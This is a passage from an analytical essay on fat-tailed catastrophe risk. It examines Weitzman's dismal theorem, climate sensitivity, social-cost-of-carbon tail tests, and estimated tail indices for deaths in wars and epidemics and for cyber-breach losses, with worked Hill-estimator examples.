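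National wealth is a natural ceiling for a public backstop, because a government can't pay out more than its economy can supply. This ceiling omits harm abroad, and it omits deaths unless the analyst assigns them a dollar value. At $1.25 million per life, the death of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $10,000 trillion, a hundred times the higher ceiling in the table.

Some people would also count the value of every future generation that a catastrophe might prevent. That ceiling could be far larger than any of the others, depending on how many people would otherwise have lived, how much weight they deserve and whether to discount their value. It leaves out the least and is relevant to whether to allow an activity at all, but it is of little use for sizing a fund, because no fund could compensate people who were never born.

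No single ceiling suits every purpose, because each of the first three applies to a different payer. Raising the ceiling from $10 billion to $10,000 trillion increases the mean loss from $10.2 million to $24 million at α = 1, from $28 million to $496 million at α = 0.8, and from $199 million to $200 billion at α = 0.5.

A regulator could therefore publish the 99% ES for several ceilings and values of α instead of choosing one pair. At α = 1, the ES is $1 billion with a $1 trillion ceiling and $1.9 billion with a $10,000 trillion ceiling, and a supervisor could reasonably require capital somewhere in that range. At α = 0.5, it is $190 billion with the lower ceiling and $20 trillion with the higher one. That range is too wide to be a sensible basis for a capital requirement, and the regulator would do better to use VaR, which is $10 billion under either ceiling, and direct limits on the activity.

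Publishing how much of each average comes from losses at the ceiling would also help. With losses capped at $1 trillion, the share is 7% at α = 1 and 50% at α = 0.5. A supervisor who saw the 50% figure would know that half of the estimate came from a single assumed number, the ceiling.

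## Whether climate damages have a tail heavy enough for the theorem

A ceiling matters little if the tail below it is thin enough, so some economists have tried to measure the tail of climate damages instead of debating where to cut it off. Nordhaus made two early attempts, one using past temperatures and the other past economic collapses.

### An upper limit from Antarctic ice

Nordhaus first objected that Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies of climate sensitivity, which overstates the uncertainty if the studies contain independent information. Suppose one study estimates a quantity from 10 observations and another from 10,000, and each observation has a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile of the error is 0.52 in the first study and 0.016 in the second. Averaging the two gives 0.27, but pooling the data gives 0.016. One of the climate studies reported an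 infinite 95th percentile, so including it would have made Weitzman's average infinite.

Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, accepts that combining independent studies of one correct model should give a thinner tail. But he argues that the combined tail should be fatter if the studies all omit the same processes, such as melting ice sheets or methane releases.

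Nordhaus then looked for an upper limit on sensitivity in the Vostok ice core from Antarctica, which records carbon dioxide and temperature over the past 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, partly because carbon dioxide warms the planet and partly because a warmer planet releases carbon dioxide. In his model,

temperature = a + b × log(CO₂) + u

log(CO₂) = m + γ × temperature + ε,

where b represents climate sensitivity, γ is the strength of the reverse effect, and u and ε are independent shocks. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide mixes the two effects, and its expected slope is

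b + γ(1 − bγ)σ²(u) / [σ²(ε) + γ²σ²(u)],

where σ² is the variance of each shock. The second term is positive as long as the climate is stable, so the slope overstates b and provides an upper limit. The estimated slope was 12.95°C. Nordhaus divided it by 1.2, because the poles warm more than the rest of the planet, and got 10.8°C with a standard error of 0.3°C. He suggested cutting off any distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C, which he thought would rule out strong tail dominance.

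That standard error measures how precisely the regression fits the ice core data and doesn't account for the possibility that the future will differ from the past. Weitzman notes that over 800,000 years carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million and never rose by more than 25 parts per million in a thousand years. When he wrote, it had reached 385 and had risen by 25 in a decade. A feedback that starts only in a much warmer world would leave no trace in the core.

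How much a temperature limit helps also depends on the damage at that limit. Conte and Kelly report that in Costello's model, society would pay 3–5% of consumption to avoid all climate damage, whether the limit is 20°C or 50°C. The model assumes that 11°C of warming costs a fifth of output. Weitzman thinks that 10–20°C might destroy everything, in which case Nordhaus's limit would not keep the expected welfare loss finite. The ice core is therefore evidence against an unlimited tail for temperature, but not against one for lost welfare.

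### Economic collapses as a guide

In his second test, Nordhaus looks at consumption directly. He argues that wars, revolutions and droughts raise many of the same questions as climate shocks, such as how well people adapt and whether they can get outside help. He also finds it hard to see how climate damage could be worse for an economy than the Second World War or a long civil war.

Nordhaus's first database, by Emi Nakamura and colleagues, covers 24 relatively developed countries over about a century. In any year, a country had a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster. On average, a disaster lasted 6.5 years and cut consumption by 30%. The second database is the Penn World Table, from which Nordhaus took output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods. The worst case was Liberia, which lost 89% of its output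 per person between 1984 and 1994. Wars and oil markets caused most of the other largest declines. Of the 25 deadliest natural disasters, only an earthquake in Iran in 1978 coincided with one of the worst economic disasters, and revolution was the more likely cause of that economic disaster.

Nordhaus fitted a Pareto distribution to the inverse of the share of output that remained. If the distribution has tail index α, the chance that consumption falls below a small share c of its earlier level is proportional to c^α, and the density is proportional to c^(α−1). Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite if η is at least α, and expected utility is infinite if η is at least α + 1.

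| Sample | Tail index (standard error) | η at which expected marginal utility becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Penn World Table, all disasters | 4.22 (0.16) | 4.22 |
| Penn World Table, declines above 70% | 2.36 (0.75) | 2.36 |
| Penn World Table, 30 largest declines over 5 to 25 years | 2.31 (0.43) | 2.31 |
| 24 countries, 50 largest disasters | 3.87 (0.55) | 3.87 |

Nordhaus took 3 as a representative tail index and concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, a value he considered higher than economists normally observe. But he applied a condition meant for the exponent of the density, which is one lower than the tail index. With a tail index of 3, the threshold for η is 3 for expected marginal utility and 4 for expected utility. The two lower thresholds in the table, at about 2.3, are well within Pindyck's range of usual estimates for η, 1.5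 to 4.

The estimates also fall, from 4.22 to 2.36, as the sample becomes more extreme. If consumption itself followed a power law near zero, the index would be the same at every cutoff. In Weitzman's model, where the logarithm of consumption follows the power law, the estimated index would keep falling as the cutoff became more extreme, eventually below any η. The observed fall is consistent with Weitzman's model, but it is weak evidence because the far end of the sample consists entirely of overlapping observations of Liberia. Nordhaus warns that the overlap makes his standard errors too small.

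He concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date". That fairly describes his evidence, but the corrected threshold makes the result less reassuring than he thought. The countries in his data could also trade with other countries and receive aid, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

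### Climate sensitivity since 2009

The feedback formula, 1.2°C/(1 − g), shows why the upper tail of climate sensitivity is so hard to measure. Sensitivity exceeds 12°C when the feedback strength g is above 0.9, and 120°C when g is above 0.99. Nordhaus's limit of 12°C therefore amounts to a claim that g can't exceed 0.9. Without such a limit, the tail depends on how much probability the analyst assigns to values of g just below 1:

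- If the density of g is roughly level there, the range above 0.99 is a tenth as likely as the range above 0.9. The tail index is then 1, and the average sensitivity is infinite.
- If the density falls in a straight line to zero at g = 1, the range above 0.99 is a hundredth as likely. The tail index is then 2, and the average is finite.

Conte and Kelly's index of 2 fits the second case. But the normal distribution that Kelly and Tan use for g has some density at g = 1, so by this calculation it gives an index of 1 unless the analyst truncates the distribution. Both indices imply an infinite variance, as Weitzman argues. Observations can hardly distinguish the two, because they differ only at values of g that would imply absurdly high temperatures.

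Researchers can lower the probability they assign to high values of climate sensitivity, and in some respects they have. Conte and Kelly credit studies of the modern temperature record with narrowing the uncertainty, especially at the upper end. The IPCC's latest assessed range is also narrower than the previous one because it combines more lines of evidence, according to the 2024 paper *network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*. But the climate models have not converged, and the upper end of their range has risen.

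More recent observational studies lean towards lower values. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) lowered the estimates based on evidence from the last ice age. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, June 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of observation. Weitzman's wider measure, which includes slow feedbacks, is closer to Earth-system sensitivity, the long-term response of the whole planet. *A tighter constraint on Earth-system sensitivity from long-term temperature and carbon-cycle observations* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2021) narrowed the range of estimates for that too. High values are still disputed in 2026, mainly because some models produce them while observations tend to favour moderate ones.

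A modest reduction at the upper end would lower Weitzman's numbers considerably. If the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded were 5°C rather than 7°C, his adjustment for feedbacks from natural stores of carbon would raise it to only 6.9°C instead of 11.5°C. Nordhaus had already objected that Weitzman gave no empirical basis for roughly doubling the percentiles and did not consider how long the extra feedbacks would take.

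This evidence supports Weitzman's critics on how likely extreme warming is, but it does not establish the shape of the tail. Studies of climate sensitivity usually report an average and a 90th or 95th percentile, and a high percentile can come from either a fat tail or a thin tail with a large variance. In 2021 Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions decline like a power law or exponentially. They also found nothing in the data to contradict Weitzman's fat tail.

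### The tail index of the social cost of carbon

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem using the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in today's money from emitting one more ton. This cost reflects temperature, damage and utility together. They restate Weitzman's result as a claim that the social cost of carbon has a tail index below 1.

A sample's average is always finite, even when the distribution's mean is infinite, so Anthoff and Tol test for an infinite mean indirectly, using the generalized central limit theorem. Under the ordinary theorem, the sum of many independent draws approaches a normal distribution if the variance is finite. The generalized version also covers draws with infinite variance, whose sum approaches a distribution with a power-law tail and an index below 2. An analyst can estimate that index and check whether it is below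 1, which would imply an infinite mean.

Anthoff and Tol ran Nordhaus's DICE, Tol's own FUND, and PAGE 100,000 times each, drawing uncertain inputs at random. The Obama administration had used all three models to set its official social cost of carbon. The table gives their maximum-likelihood estimates of the tail index when η is 1, for three rates of pure time preference (the rate at which the model discounts future utility). Equity weights give a dollar of damage more weight in a poor region than in a rich one.

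| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE, with equity weights | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND, with equity weights | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| FUND, without equity weights | 0.61 | 1.00 | 3.5 |

DICE and PAGE give finite means at every discount rate, which supports Nordhaus. FUND's results support Weitzman at low discount rates, even though its average cost estimates are the lowest of the three. At a 1% discount rate, its mean cost is $16 per ton of carbon, against $70 in DICE and $100 in PAGE.

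The difference arises mainly from how each model treats damage. DICE reduces consumption by a proportion, so some consumption always remains. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, which can fall to zero if the damage is large enough. PAGE also subtracts damage, but it draws its uncertain inputs from triangular distributions, which have a lowest and a highest possible value, so its tail is thin by construction.

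Discounting matters because the worst outcomes lie far in the future. Higher risk aversion usually makes catastrophe count for more, but discounting can reverse this. In FUND, with equity weights and time preference at 1%, raising risk aversion (η) from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts the tail index from 0.49 to 1.4, which means a thinner tail. A higher η also discounts the future more heavily when incomes are projected to grow, and here that outweighs the extra weight it gives to catastrophe.

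Anthoff and Tol consider the discount rates in recent official American estimates high enough to avoid an infinite mean. Their maximum-likelihood indices for FUND are 1.03 at a constant rate of 2.5% and 1.27 at 3%. But another of their methods, based on quantiles, gives 0.88 and 0.85 at those rates. At 5%, both methods give an index well above 1.

They also collected 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The tail index of these estimates was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.34. It fell to 1.08 when they gave more weight to the estimates that each paper's authors preferred, and rose to 1.22 when they also weighted papers by quality. An index in this range implies an infinite variance, but the standard errors are too large to establish whether the mean exists.

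According to the working paper, these estimates "cannot reject" the theorem, while the journal version, *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), finds "qualified support" for it. "Cannot reject" fits the working paper's figures better, because all of the central estimates are above 1. The sample ends in 2020, and later collections like the *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (2024) include newer work, such as results from the 2023 version of DICE.

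### Tails that modellers choose

In a simulation, the modeller chooses the distribution of every input, including the spread that Weitzman treats as unknown. A thin tail in DICE or PAGE therefore shows that the theorem does not hold under those models' assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions are right. Likewise, FUND's fat tail might reflect a real danger, or it might come from running equations far outside the conditions Tol designed them for.

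Published estimates have a different weakness. Authors and referees screen them, which could remove extreme estimates that are correct. Anthoff and Tol see this screening as an advantage because it removes some results of mechanical extrapolation. Many of the papers also use the same three models, so the 2,786 estimates contain much less information than 2,786 independent observations would.

A large sample can still miss the part of the tail that matters. Suppose a model, like Perrier's mixture for AI failures, had a one-in-a-million chance in each run of drawing its result from a distribution with an infinite mean. A sample of 100,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of containing no such draw, and the estimated tail would then look thin. A sample can also make the tail look too heavy, because a distribution with a distant upper limit can look like an unbounded power law. In FUND, with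 equity weights, η at 1 and time preference at 1%, the index is below 1 when estimated from the most extreme 0.5% of results, or 500 runs out of 100,000, but rises above 1 when more of the sample is included.

Anthoff and Tol recommend running such tests routinely before governments use a model's results, and ignoring any average that the tests suggest doesn't exist. This is sensible advice, but an index above 1 is less informative than one below it, because a modeller can get an index above 1 simply by capping the inputs, as PAGE does. When the index is below 1, the model's average may depend on a few extreme runs.

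## Estimated tail indices for deaths in wars and pandemics

Wars and epidemics have left long records of deaths, so researchers can estimate their tails from past events, whereas the tail of a climate damage simulation depends on the inputs that modellers choose. The best-known studies put the tail index (α) below 1 for both wars and epidemics, although some of the estimates are based on a few dozen events.

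### How to estimate a tail index

A power law usually fits only the largest events, so the analyst first chooses a threshold and sets aside everything below it. The simplest method after that is the Hill estimator. If X₁ is the largest loss and Xₖ the smallest of the k losses kept, then

α = k / [ln(X₁/Xₖ) + ln(X₂/Xₖ) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ)].

A heavier tail spreads the losses further above the threshold, which makes the sum larger and α smaller.

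Suppose the five largest losses are $200 million, $100 million, $40 million, $20 million and $10 million. Dividing each by the smallest gives 20, 10, 4, 2 and 1, and the logarithms of these ratios are 3.00, 2.30, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. They add up to 7.38, so α = 5/7.38 = 0.68. Some versions of the formula use k − 1 in place of k, which gives 0.54. Raising the threshold to $40 million leaves three losses, and the original formula then gives 1.19. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, so the same record can imply an infinite mean or a finite one, depending on the threshold.

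The estimator is less sensitive than the average to doubtful figures. If the largest loss was actually $400 million, the average of the five losses rises from $74 million to $114 million, but α falls only from 0.68 to 0.62.

The other common method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold u:

P(X − u > w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw/β)^(−1/ξ),

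where β sets the scale and ξ = 1/α. For a large class of distributions, the excesses approach this shape as the threshold rises. Once they have reached it, raising the threshold further changes β but not ξ. An estimate that keeps drifting as the threshold rises is therefore a sign that the data don't follow a settled power law.

A low threshold includes ordinary events that follow a different distribution, while a high one leaves few events for the estimate. Chen and Wang advise plotting the Hill estimate against k, the number of largest events used, and looking for a range where it is stable, often in the top 1–5% of the sample. In a list of 72 epidemics, 5% is fewer than four events. Researchers who study wars and epidemics use a much larger share of their lists, which is easier to defend because those lists already exclude small events.

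Confidence intervals are also wide when there are few extreme events. The standard error of the Hill estimate is about α/√k if the tail is an exact power law and the events are independent. For the 95% interval to lie wholly below 1, an estimate of 0.7 requires about 21 extreme events and an estimate of 0.9 requires about 310. The generalized Pareto fit also estimates β, so the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, and the number of events required when α is 0.7 rises from 21 to more than 120.

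### Converting between exponents

Papers report the same tail as α, as ξ = 1/α or as the density exponent, α + 1. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, which is equivalent to a ξ of 1 or more, or a density exponent of 2 or less.

Many authors write α for the density exponent, so the symbol alone doesn't identify a tail index. Two of the main studies of war report values of 1.50 and 1.53. The 1.50 is a ξ, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.67, while the 1.53 is a density exponent, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.53. Anyone who mistook the 1.53 for a tail index would conclude that the mean is finite.

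### Wars

Cirillo and Taleb compiled 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians combined. The list includes civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimate ξ at 1.50 (standard error 0.12), which corresponds to a tail index of 0.67 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.80).

They repeated the analysis after scaling each death toll to today's population. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become about 228 million, fewer than the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, whose attributed toll rises from 13 million to about 389 million. The tail index hardly changes, though, falling to 0.63 with an interval from 0.55 to 0.75.

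Many of the old figures are little better than guesses, and estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb drew each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and ξ barely changed. They also resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, and ξ was 1 or below in less than 0.5% of the samples. These are good tests for errors in individual counts, but they help less in deciding what counts as one war. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, and splitting them up would shrink some of the largest events. Cirillo and Taleb considered cutting events off at 25 years but found no reason to prefer 25 to 17.

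*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a narrower and more reliable record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The record counts only battle deaths, so its figure for the Second World War is 16.6 million. A power law fitted to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths has a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, an estimate first published in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018). The tail index is one less than the exponent, or 0.53, with an interval from about 0.39 to 0.67. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the power law above the threshold, but smaller wars follow a more curved pattern.

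Clauset did not scale deaths by population. He argues that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. He accepts that population has some effect on the size of wars, though probably not a simple one. Scaling matters a good deal in the debate over whether war has declined, because the world's population has grown and dividing by it makes old wars look larger relative to recent ones. It has much less effect on the tail in Cirillo and Taleb's figures.

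Mixing different kinds of war could matter more. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, followed annual battle deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Deaths in a civil war were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold, and the changes in interstate wars looked statistically similar. Repeated multiplication can turn a small war into an enormous one. But civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while interstate wars remained at risk of escalating further. Since 1946 the average interstate war has killed about 93,000 people in battle and the average civil war about 21,000. A single index for both, like Cirillo and Taleb's, may therefore understate the tail for interstate wars and overstate it for civil wars. The evidence on interstate escalation is thin, however, because only 18 interstate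 wars in the data lasted more than a year.

The index also depends on what the researcher counts as an event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but about 2.5 for the individual clashes and attacks within a war. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* also finds values around 2.5 for events in Colombia's armed conflict. A density exponent of 2.5 corresponds to a tail index of 1.5, so the number of deaths per attack has a finite mean even though the number per war appears not to.

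### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The mean death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total. They fitted the tail using the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.62, which gives a tail index (1/ξ) of 0.62. Their main analysis uses deaths unscaled by population, but they report that scaling leads to the same conclusions.

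Only 25 epidemics lie above that threshold, so the standard error of ξ is 0.52. The 95% interval for the tail index runs from 0.38 to 1.66, which includes many values for which the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb stress that ξ stayed above 1 in 10,000 versions of the data in which they randomly altered every death toll by up to 20%. This shows that the estimate can withstand errors in the records, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 extreme events.

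In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths divided by its duration and by the world's population at the time. Their record covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have death counts. For intensities above one death per million people a year, they estimate ξ at 1.40, which is a tail index of 0.71. About 151 epidemics lie above that level, so the standard error formula gives an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.98 for the tail index. The estimate changed little when they varied the threshold or altered each intensity by up to 50%.

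| Study | Events above threshold | Reported exponent | Tail index α (95% interval) | Scaled by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb, wars | 331 | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) | No |
| Clauset, interstate wars | 51 | Density, 1.53 | 0.53 (0.39–0.67) | No |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | 25 | ξ = 1.62 | 0.62 (0.38–1.66) | No |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics | 151 | ξ = 1.40 | 0.71 (0.56–0.98) | Yes, and per year |

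The two estimates for epidemics are close, but Cirillo and Taleb's is for total deaths, while Marani and colleagues' is for intensity, or deaths per year. If one epidemic kills 10 million people in a year and another kills 10 million over 20 years, Cirillo and Taleb treat them as equal, although the first is 20 times as intense. Intensity is a better guide to whether hospitals would cope, while total deaths are a better guide to the eventual loss. Marani and colleagues also prefer intensity because it has no upper limit, unlike total deaths, but this is true only of very short epidemics, since one that lasts a year or more can't kill more than 100% of the population a year.

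The records differ too. Marani and colleagues left out ongoing epidemics, those that vaccines or treatments ended, and everything after 1945, so their index describes epidemics that ended without modern medicine. Cirillo and Taleb included recent outbreaks, even COVID-19 in its first months. Marani and colleagues kept old epidemics that had no death count in their record and assumed, from historical accounts, that these fell below their threshold.

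Random errors in the counts matter little in either study because both methods depend on ratios between death tolls. Systematic exaggeration could matter more, for example if chroniclers inflated the death tolls of the worst plagues more than those of the mild ones. But a true index of 1 would be estimated as 0.62 only if every tenfold difference in actual deaths were recorded as a 41-fold difference.

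### The lognormal alternative

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes that epidemic deaths follow a power law. He fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, to the same 72 epidemics and found that it describes the whole list well. He estimates a power-law index of only 0.34 above a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, but the estimate keeps rising as the threshold rises, as it would if the data were lognormal. A power law fits as well as the lognormal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

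Corral also simulated 72 lognormal death tolls and applied Cirillo and Taleb's checks to them. One check is the largest event's share of all deaths, which should shrink towards zero as the record grows if the mean is finite. In the simulated data this share stayed as high as in the real data, so a sample this small can make a finite mean look infinite.

Choosing the lognormal makes less difference in practice than in theory. With Corral's fitted values, the mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. If the distribution stops at 8 billion deaths, the mean is about 11 million, still more than twice the recorded average of 4.9 million.

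### What the estimates mean when deaths have a limit

Since deaths can't exceed the world's population, an estimated index describes only how quickly probability falls across the range of recorded events. For epidemics above Cirillo and Taleb's threshold, that range runs from 200,000 to 137.5 million deaths. The world's population is 58 times that upper figure, and no recorded epidemic falls between the two.

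Extending the fitted curve into that gap gives strange results. Taken literally, Clauset's power law implies a war with more than 8 billion battle deaths about once every 6,000 years. If the power law for epidemics, with α = 0.62, holds from 200,000 deaths up to a cutoff at 8 billion, epidemics deadlier than the Black Death account for about 80% of the average death toll.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, shows how little we can learn about this gap from the data. He compared an unlimited power law with several versions capped at the world's population, including the one behind Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean. They are almost identical up to a billion deaths, and the chance that even one of 72 epidemics would exceed a billion is about 1%, so we can't use the record to tell them apart. Yet the average death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranges from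 2.7 million to 29.9 million across the capped versions. He had already used most of these versions to criticize the shadow mean. He concludes that the missing observations are a bigger problem than the infinite mean.

This also qualifies the finding that recorded averages understate the danger. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the true average for epidemics above their threshold at 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million in the record. For wars with unscaled deaths, they estimate that the recorded average is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 7.5. But 5 of Corral's 11 variants give an average for epidemics below the recorded one. The lowest of these is hard to believe because its tail starts to fade at death tolls well below the Black Death's. A planner should therefore assume that the recorded average is probably too low, but by an unknown amount.

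The estimates are more useful for comparing events within the recorded range. With an index between 0.53 and 0.71, a war or epidemic ten times as deadly is only about three to five times rarer. With an index of 2 it would be a hundred times rarer. A health ministry that prepares only for an outbreak of typical size is therefore ignoring much larger ones that are not much less likely. (Turning deaths into monetary losses requires further assumptions.)

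A planner also needs to know how often such events begin, which the tail index doesn't measure. Marani and colleagues assume that the tail has stayed the same since 1600, while the number of epidemics a year has varied ninefold. In the corrected version of their paper, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% since 1600, and the return time today is 879 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the yearly chance would roughly triple. The return time was 400 years before the 2023 correction, which more than halved today's estimated risk but left the tail index at 0.71.

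Long quiet periods are weak evidence that the risk has fallen. In Cirillo and Taleb's record, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Clauset estimates that any hundred years has a 43% chance of including a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, if the process that generates wars hasn't changed. The relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before he could reject that assumption with confidence.

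## Estimated tail indices for cyber and operational losses

Cyber incidents resemble AI failures more closely than wars or epidemics do, since many start with a flaw in widely used software. Researchers have estimated the tails of cyber losses from data on stolen records, police complaints and insurance claims. Banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, are also relevant because regulators once let banks set their own capital by fitting tails to these losses, then withdrew the permission.

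### Stolen records

The early studies count stolen personal records, such as card numbers and medical files, because far more breaches have a published record count than a published cost. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) uses 956 breaches, mostly American, from 2000 to November 2008. It estimates a tail index (α) of 0.7 ± 0.1 for breaches of more than about 70,000 records. The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006, but the index stayed about the same, and it was similar for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions.

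They attribute much of the heavy tail, and therefore the low index, to differences in the size of organizations. Company sizes roughly follow a power law with an index of 1, and the largest breaches grow roughly as the number of employees raised to the power 1.3. If every breach grew this way, the index would be 1/1.3, or about 0.77. No single organization can lose more records than it holds.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases and studied the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were less than a tenth of all events but accounted for about 99% of the stolen records. The estimated tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 (standard error 0.05) to 0.37 in 2015, so the tail became heavier. They also found a maximum breach size, about 200 million records in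 2015 and growing, which makes the mean finite.

Estimating a maximum from observed losses is risky. Wheatley and colleagues warned that a breach at an internet giant might exceed their estimate of 224 million records. In 2017 Yahoo announced that a theft in 2013, within the period they studied, had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. With their tail index for 2015, raising the maximum to 3 billion records increases the mean size of a large breach from about 6 million records to 32 million.

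In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest studied a decade of American breaches compiled by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. They found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, described the sizes well, and that breaches had not grown larger or more frequent. This conflicts less with Wheatley and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Edwards and colleagues described breaches of all sizes while Wheatley and colleagues fitted only the largest, and a lognormal with a wide spread can resemble a power law over that range.

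### Losses in money

In 2019, Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs extracted cyber incidents from a database of operational losses, 1,579 of them according to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022). Chen and Wang cite Eling and Wirfs's work and a related paper for a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite mean.

The commercial data firm Advisen has a larger collection. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 Advisen events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, under 3%, had both a recorded monetary loss and basic information about the company. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes an infinite mean as typical of cyber losses and adapts its forecasting tests to work when the mean is infinite.

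Dacorogna and colleagues found that losses reported in complaints to the French gendarmerie, which polices small towns and the countryside, have a finite mean. Between July 2015 and April 2019, 60,985 complaints reported a loss in euros. For losses above €9,999, they estimated a tail index of 1.24, with an interval from 1.21 to 1.26. That interval seems too narrow. They count 2,994 losses above the threshold, and with that many, the usual standard error formula for this kind of fit gives an interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, which is still above 1.

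But the Hill estimator gives an index of 1.04 at the same threshold, and Dacorogna and colleagues report an interval of 0.73 to 1.82, which doesn't exclude an infinite mean. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) also finds that the choice of estimator critically affects the estimated tail index, and it traces the consequences for premiums.

Most of the complaints in the French data probably came from individuals, and 87.5% of those reporting losses above €500 concerned fraud. The finite mean is therefore weak evidence about what a failure at a major software supplier might cost, although it is good evidence about what cybercrime costs ordinary victims.

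The newest estimate comes from insurers' claims from 2020 to 2024, which Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) grouped by common cause using an AI model in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They found over 150 events with at least two victims each, linked to more than 5,000 claims. They measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. The density exponent is 1.74, so the tail index is 0.74. The 95% interval would be about 0.62 to 0.86 if all 150 events lay above the fitted threshold, and wider if fewer did. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fit slightly better, but not significantly.

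| Study | Data | Unit | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches | Stolen records | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 619 large breaches | Stolen records | 0.57 in 2007, 0.37 in 2015 |
| Eling and Wirfs | 1,579 incidents | Money | 0.6–0.7 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | 60,985 complaints | Euros | 1.24 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 shared events | Weighted victims | 0.74 |

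Henderson and colleagues assume that an event the size of their largest, the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, costs $2 billion. An event 100 times larger would then cost $200 billion and happen about once in 206 years, which they consider bearable for the global insurance market. Their other results are less reassuring. The last column below divides each loss by its return period.

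| Size relative to MOVEit | Assumed loss | Average return period | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion |

The rarer events cost more per year than the common ones, as expected when the tail index is below 1. An insurer who prepared only for the $200 billion event would miss much of the expected cost, unless something prevents larger events. The return periods are also very uncertain. When Henderson and colleagues resampled their data, the 206-year return period had a standard deviation of 621 years.

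### From records to money

An index for stolen records doesn't carry over directly to money. Malavasi and colleagues cite evidence from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that the logarithm of the cost rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of records. The cost is then proportional to the number of records raised to some power b, and

α for money = (α for records)/b.

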